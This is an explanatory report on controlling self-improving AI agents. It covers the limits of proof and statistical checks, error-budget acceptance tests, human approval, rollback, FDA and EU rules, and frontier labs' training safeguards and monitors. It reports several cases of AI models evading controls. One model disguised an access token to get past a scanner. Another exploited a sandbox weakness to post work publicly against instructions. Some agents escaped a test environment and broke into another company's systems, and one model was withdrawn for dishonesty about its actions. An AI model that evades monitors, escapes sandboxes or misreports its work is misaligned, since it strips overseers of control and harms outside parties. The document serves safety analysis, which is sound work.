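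An agent that approves changes only with a proof can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that successor would need a still weaker one for the next version. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the dilemma for such agents. If their reasoning is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and they may approve obviously bad changes, but if it isn't powerful enough, they can't approve even obviously good ones.

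Current agents accept updates on the basis of tests, so the obstacle doesn't affect them directly. It applies only when an agent has to trust a successor in general, without being able to examine the successor's future reasoning in advance. Ren and colleagues see a wider version of the problem, in which a weaker system has to judge a more capable successor. Song and colleagues' results with more capable models showed that tests don't remove this difficulty.

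### When an agent outgrows its evidence

Even when trust is not a problem, an agent can change itself so much that its tests no longer provide evidence of improvement. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025; first titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*) shows when this happens.

Suppose the billing agent predicts from an invoice's amount whether a customer will dispute it. It uses a polynomial to separate "yes" from "no", and it may raise the degree whenever this improves the fit. A polynomial of degree 29 can match any pattern of answers on 30 past invoices with different amounts, even random answers. So although each increase in the degree improved the fit, a perfect score on those invoices is no evidence that the agent will predict the next one correctly.

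The VC dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of examples for which a family of predictors can match every possible set of yes-or-no answers, and for these polynomials it is the degree plus one. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner is guaranteed to learn from a finite number of examples, whatever the distribution of data, if and only if the set of all predictors it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each step is therefore not enough if the steps can continue forever.

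They propose two checks on each update. The new predictor must belong to a family whose VC dimension is at most K, which people fix before looking at the validation data. Its error on n validation examples must also satisfy

error(new) ≤ error(old) − (2ε + τ), with ε ≈ √[(K + log(1/δ)) / n]

up to a constant factor. Here δ is the accepted chance that the validation check misleads, and τ is the guaranteed real improvement. With K = 10, δ = 0.05 and 1,300 examples, ε is about 0.1, so the measured error has to fall by more than 20 percentage points. With 130,000 examples, about 2 points plus τ would be enough. Such a process must also end. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and each update removes at least 2 points, the agent can accept at most ten updates.

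The guarantee holds only if the checks stay intact. An agent that can edit them may have a reason to weaken them, since a looser limit would permit updates that look useful. Wang and colleagues suggest making the checks unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring any change to them to preserve the same limit. They note that whatever protects the checks would also need protection, and they don't claim to have solved this problem.

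*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to safety. Human feedback and written principles also give a model only a limited set of signals to generalise from. If an agent's self-edits expand what it can represent without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer carry over to new situations, which would make human feedback less effective.

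These results assume independent examples from one unchanging distribution, whereas an agent's tasks change over time, partly because of its own updates. The proof that learning breaks down under repeated edits also assumes that the agent's objective rewards added flexibility for its own sake. Learning can still work in practice without a guarantee for every possible distribution. Large neural networks, for example, often generalise well although they are far too flexible for such guarantees to be useful. The practical lesson is that an agent that can add unlimited notes, tools and code shouldn't keep using the same 50 tests as proof that it is improving.

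### Is the main problem control or feedback?

Ren and colleagues describe the field's primary goal as "controllable evolution, or adaptation, from experience with minimal or even no human input". But *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a survey posted without peer review, identifies the central constraints as feedback quality, interactions between updates, and independent validation.

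The two surveys disagree less than these statements suggest, because one describes a goal and the other obstacles. Ren and colleagues also say the field needs robust feedback, continuous evaluation and safe designs for self-modification. However, their goal is an agent that adapts with no human input. Such an agent may stay within limits that people set beforehand, but people would have little part in directing or inspecting what it learns.

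Updates can interact in harmful ways, which is a problem for both feedback and control. Suppose one update lets the billing agent delete test accounts without confirmation, and another makes it label long-inactive accounts as test accounts. Each might pass its own tests, but together they let the agent delete real customers' accounts. A hundred updates form 4,950 pairs, and few companies would test them all. Better feedback could expose the bad combination, but someone would still have to recover the accounts and work out which update to remove.

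Even if people can inspect, stop and reverse an agent's updates at will, the power to undo an update is of little use when poor feedback keeps them from telling whether it helped. ACE came close to this situation on financial labeling, where its notes were readable but made its results worse when it didn't receive the correct answers.

If feedback measured everything people cared about, including safety, rare events and long-term effects, an acceptance test based on it would reject every harmful update, and much of the control problem would disappear. The problem would return if the company changed its refund policy and the agent had a reason to keep the old goal, as in Everitt and colleagues' model, or if other agents had already copied the old lesson. In those cases, accurate feedback would show that the agent was wrong but wouldn't give anyone a way to correct it.

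Current agents' updates probably go wrong more because of poor feedback than because people can't stop or reverse them. Cursor could always have stopped training Composer, and Shao and colleagues could delete the memories that made their coding agent less safe. In both cases, the updates went wrong because the feedback rewarded the wrong behaviour or left out safety. Control becomes a separate problem as agents gain more power over their own checks, goals and copies, because people may then find a fault but be unable to fix it.

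## Which controls on updates exist, and how well do they work?

A company that lets an agent change itself can apply controls after the agent proposes an update and before the update affects every customer. Suppose the billing agent keeps finding invoices that the system has sent twice, so it writes a tool that cancels the second invoice whenever two match in customer, amount and date. If a customer places two identical orders on one day, the tool will wrongly cancel one of the invoices.

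Several controls could stop this tool or limit the damage.

| Control | In the billing project | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit limits | The agent can add tools but can't edit the tests, the logs or its own permissions | The agent weakens the checks | The agent can't repair a bad test |
| Isolated testing | The tool first runs on copies of invoices, with no connection to customers | The trial itself does harm | Building a realistic copy |
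| Acceptance test | A fixed program compares the agent with and without the tool | Useless or harmful updates take effect | Test tasks, computing time and some lost improvements |
| Human approval | A person must approve any tool that cancels records or moves money | Harm that the tests don't measure | Reviewers' time |
| Gradual release | The tool handles 1% of invoices at first | A rare fault reaches everyone at once | A delay before most users benefit |
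| Logging and rollback | The company records each change and keeps old versions | A fault stays in place | Storage, and sometimes the loss of later updates |

### Edit limits and isolated testing

An edit limit needs something outside the agent to enforce it, such as file permissions. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "protected verification layer" that no update may change or bypass. It contains the evaluator, the access to test data, the acceptance program and the record of earlier attempts. If the billing tests contain a mistake, the agent has to ask a person to correct it. This is slower, but it prevents the agent from changing a valid test just to pass it.

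An agent can get around a limit on single actions by reaching a forbidden result through a series of permitted steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, which kept the scanner from detecting the token. The model wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

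Isolated testing, or sandboxing, can fail in a similar way. In the same period of internal use, OpenAI told the model to report its results on a training benchmark only through the company's Slack channels. The benchmark's instructions asked participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from a more serious escape in July that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

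For an ordinary company, a more likely problem is that the sandbox leaves something out, since the billing agent probably wouldn't look for holes in it. If the copied invoices come from a week in which nobody placed two identical orders, the tool will work perfectly in the sandbox, but the test won't show how it handles such orders.

### An acceptance test with an error budget

After the trial, the system must decide whether to adopt the tool. Under Ren and colleagues' acceptance rule, the system keeps the old scaffold unless the new one passes the test V, but the rule doesn't specify how strict V should be. A test that wrongly passes one useless update in twenty is too lenient for a system that makes hundreds of these decisions, though it would be tolerable for a single one.

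The Statistical Gödel Machine, the system that Wu and colleagues propose, spreads a fixed error budget over all the decisions. It replaces the Gödel machine's proof of improvement with a statistical test. The company chooses δ, the largest chance it will tolerate of ever adopting an update that doesn't raise the agent's true average score. One way to divide this budget is to allow attempt number k an error probability of

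α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With δ = 5%, the allowed chance of error is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second, 0.42% for the third, 0.25% for the fourth and 0.045% for the tenth. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first K allowances add up to δ[1 − 1/(K + 1)], which stays below 5% however many attempts there are. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if each proposal depends on the results of earlier ones.

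Suppose the agent with the invoice tool solves 30 test tasks that the current agent fails, and fails 12 that the current agent solves. A tool that made no difference would do at least this well only about 0.40% of the time. That is strong enough evidence for the invoice tool to pass as the first, second or third attempt, but not as the fourth. Failed attempts also use up their allowance, because otherwise the agent could resubmit a useless tool until it passed by luck.

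The system must fix the candidate, the scoring rule and the test before it sees any confirmation results. It also draws a new sample of test tasks for every attempt, whereas Sun and colleagues' REUSE method uses the same tasks again. The samples may come from a fixed pool and may repeat earlier tasks, but the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool.

If these conditions hold and the measure never changes, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted update raises the agent's true average score. The system may still accept no updates, since a gate that rejects every proposal also meets the error limit.

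The evidence gets more expensive as the allowances shrink. For one simple version of the test, Wu and colleagues show that the following number of comparisons is enough to accept a real improvement of size μ with probability at least 1 − β:

n > (2/μ²) × [√log(1/α_k) + √log(1/β)]²

To have an 80% chance of accepting an improvement of 5 percentage points, this test needs about 8,100 comparisons on the first attempt and 13,100 on the tenth. Other tests can need fewer, but the billing project is unlikely to have thousands of suitable tasks.

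Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that chose settings for numerical integration, where they could calculate the true effect of every update. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 rounds. When the program accepted any update that looked good on eight tasks, 76.5% of the sequences included at least one update that didn't help. With the error budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took 8.9 times as many comparisons. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate for each update also accepted no unhelpful updates and reached the same success rate, with slightly fewer comparisons than the error budget, so the benefit came from careful testing, not the shared budget.

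In simulations with noisier results, the error budget reduced the share of sequences containing a false acceptance to between 0.15% and 0.20%, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the ordinary test. But nearly all the errors it prevented were updates that made no difference, and the budget also led the test to reject more of the useful ones, so the final scores were lower. An error budget is therefore most useful when even a neutral update causes problems, for example because each one adds code that somebody has to maintain.

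A small demonstration applied the gate to two updates of an image classifier. The first update corrected 3,941 of the current model's wrong answers and made 954 correct ones wrong, and the gate accepted it. The second had gained 0.43 percentage points on the development images, but on the confirmation images it corrected 401 answers and made 405 wrong, so the gate kept the existing model. Two decisions are too few to show how often the gate would be wrong over a long run.

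The guarantee covers only what the score measures. If none of the billing tests includes a customer with two identical orders, the invoice tool may pass because it does raise the average score. Accepting it wouldn't count as an error, so the 5% limit doesn't protect against the cancelled invoices. Wu and colleagues note that their method doesn't limit catastrophic losses and can't fix a badly chosen objective. The company also needs new evidence if it starts serving different customers.

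*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies a similar gate to an agent's edits of its own scaffold. The agent can change its strategy advice, its step limit and the threshold at which it has to make an edit. Each accepted change can alter the situations in which the system judges the next one, so the test corrects for this shift. The statistical parts are well established, but Sengupta doesn't prove that they remain safe together when the agent may learn to exploit weaknesses in the test.

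### Human approval and gradual release

A reviewer could notice the problem with identical orders even if no test covers it. To keep the workload manageable, the company can require approval only for updates that could do serious harm. If 20 of the billing agent's 500 daily updates affect money, deletion or permissions, one person spending ten minutes on each can review them in three hours and twenty minutes.

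The sorting rule then becomes part of the control, and it should depend on what an update can reach, because the agent's own description may be wrong. An agent might describe a tool as "Tidy duplicate entries," which sounds harmless, but a program can detect that the tool has permission to cancel invoices.

There is little good evidence on how often reviewers catch harmful self-updates, but people have sometimes rejected a finished model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went ahead without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The case shows that a company will sometimes give up a release when tests reveal a decline in safety, but not how many harmful changes pass both the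 tests and the reviewers.

Gradual release exposes an update to real conditions while limiting the number of people it can hurt. If the invoice tool makes a mistake on one invoice in 1,000, a trial on 300 invoices has only a 26% chance of including one, while a trial on 3,000 has a 95% chance. The company also has to recognise the mistake, and a customer who receives one invoice instead of two may not complain.

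Limited release worked partly as intended for OpenAI's long-running model. Employees used the model under monitoring, and it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

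This is useful evidence, but it comes from the company that built the safeguards, and its engineers already knew about the replayed cases. The limited release also didn't keep every effect inside the company, since the post on GitHub was public.

### What rollback can't restore

Suppose the billing company discovers the fault after two weeks. If it has kept the old scaffold, it can restore Σ and remove the tool within a minute, but this won't undo what the tool has already done. In those two weeks, the tool may have cancelled 60 genuine invoices, and customers may have received cancellation notices and closed their books for the month.

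To repair the damage, the company needs to issue new invoices and write to the customers, which requires a log of every invoice the tool cancelled. A log of updates alone would identify the faulty tool but not the 60 affected customers. The company could also have reduced the damage by holding each cancellation for a day before sending it.

Copies are harder to deal with. OpenAI quickly closed its model's submission on GitHub, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting submissions cited the method. One came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which built the method into its entry and credited the source during an evaluation by the company Prime Intellect. The copied idea was useful in this case, but a faulty tool or a leaked customer list could spread just as easily.

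A model can also pass on its faults through training data. If the billing agent has written 10,000 example answers for another model, restoring the agent leaves both the examples and the other model unchanged. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI, in its training guidelines, asks developers to make it easy to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, including its use to generate data or grade other models. A developer can use such records to identify what needs replacing, but may still have to repeat the later training.

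### Rules for products that change after approval

Regulators face a similar problem when they approve a product that will keep changing. Reviewing every update would delay improvements, but a single approval for all future versions would provide little assurance. The United States and the European Union both let manufacturers describe some changes in advance.

In the US, a manufacturer of medical devices normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in 2022, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which the agency finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

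- a description of the planned modifications,
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them,
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

For software that detects fractures in X-rays, the plan might permit retraining on images from additional scanners. The protocol would specify the data, the minimum accuracy and what happens if a new version fails. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can also cover updates that the software installs automatically. A version that also detected tumours would fall outside the plan, because the device must keep its intended use.

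The approach suits an agent that makes foreseeable changes, such as retraining on new images, but is much less suitable for one that invents tools nobody expected. The acceptance standard also matters. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on "bio-creep" in medical software, in which a product gradually gets worse over a series of updates because each version only has to be about as good as the one before. If each update may lose one percentage point, ten updates can lose ten. Comparing each new version with the original as well as with the previous version would expose the decline.

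Three provisions of the EU's AI Act bear directly on systems that keep learning. They apply to high-risk systems, which include software for assessing individuals' creditworthiness but probably not an agent that only formats invoices.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes to a learning system if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The exemption resembles the FDA's plan, but the provider often performs the conformity assessment itself.

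Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a credit model wrongly rejects most applicants from one district. Its new training data won't show whether they would have repaid, so it will contain little evidence of the mistake. Developers must eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible and address any that remain with suitable measures, but the article doesn't prescribe a particular test.

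These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products other EU safety laws already cover. There is therefore no enforcement record to show how well the provisions work.

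### Laboratory controls on training

Rules for finished products come too late to prevent harm during training. Ren and colleagues' definition of self-improvement includes reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts. In 2026, this kind of training itself became a safety problem. That July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

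OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set a policy for dangerous capabilities, including AI self-improvement. It required safeguards before release for models with "High" capabilities, and also during development for models with "Critical" capabilities. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the policy, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported.

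OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI expanded during this time. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine its actions and available reasoning. The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of the model use it monitors.

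A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives OpenAI's figures for the monitoring, which flagged the breach within 15 minutes. A person began to review the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the recorded July incident with the new safeguards, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. The September result is more convincing because it came from a new incident, but it shows only that the monitor shortened an escape.

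Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the training environment, as it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. In a passage quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company reports that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. It found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. The company fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access. It is too early to know whether escapes will become rarer.

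The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risk, found several more weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

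### Safety cases for training runs

During the September pause, OpenAI also published guidelines on what should happen before a run begins or continues. They centre on the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies the idea to training, but calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

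The written argument covers the model's alignment, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes how the review should work. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the argument, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. After a serious incident, the company should investigate the cause and publish its findings.

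Several of these measures address the faulty feedback that makes updates go wrong. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists reviewing training data, penalising attempts to exploit the test environment, and withholding the model's reasoning from automated graders. The last measure is included because a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. The guidelines also recommend storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model.

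In September, OpenAI said it was implementing the recommendations. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also acknowledged that these requirements slow releases. However, OpenAI hasn't shown that a safety case or a dissenting report has stopped a dangerous run that the older checks would have allowed.

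### Outside evaluators

A company that writes and judges its own safety case has a conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise.

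Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study how the models work internally. The evaluators will see unreleased models and some training data, but they have no access to Slack and can speak only to certain employees. METR had proposed a broader survey. None of the four will primarily check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

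The terms also limit what the public can learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say that OpenAI declined to confirm a finding. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

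Anthropic has pledged to give evaluators more access than OpenAI's agreements provide, but the pledge is not evidence that the evaluators will find problems or that the company will act on them. The first published assessments should give a better idea of both. An evaluator's report that led a laboratory to change or stop a training run would be much stronger evidence.

Competition discourages such a decision. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, OpenAI has proposed that laboratories agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the threshold or what a laboratory would have to do to pass.
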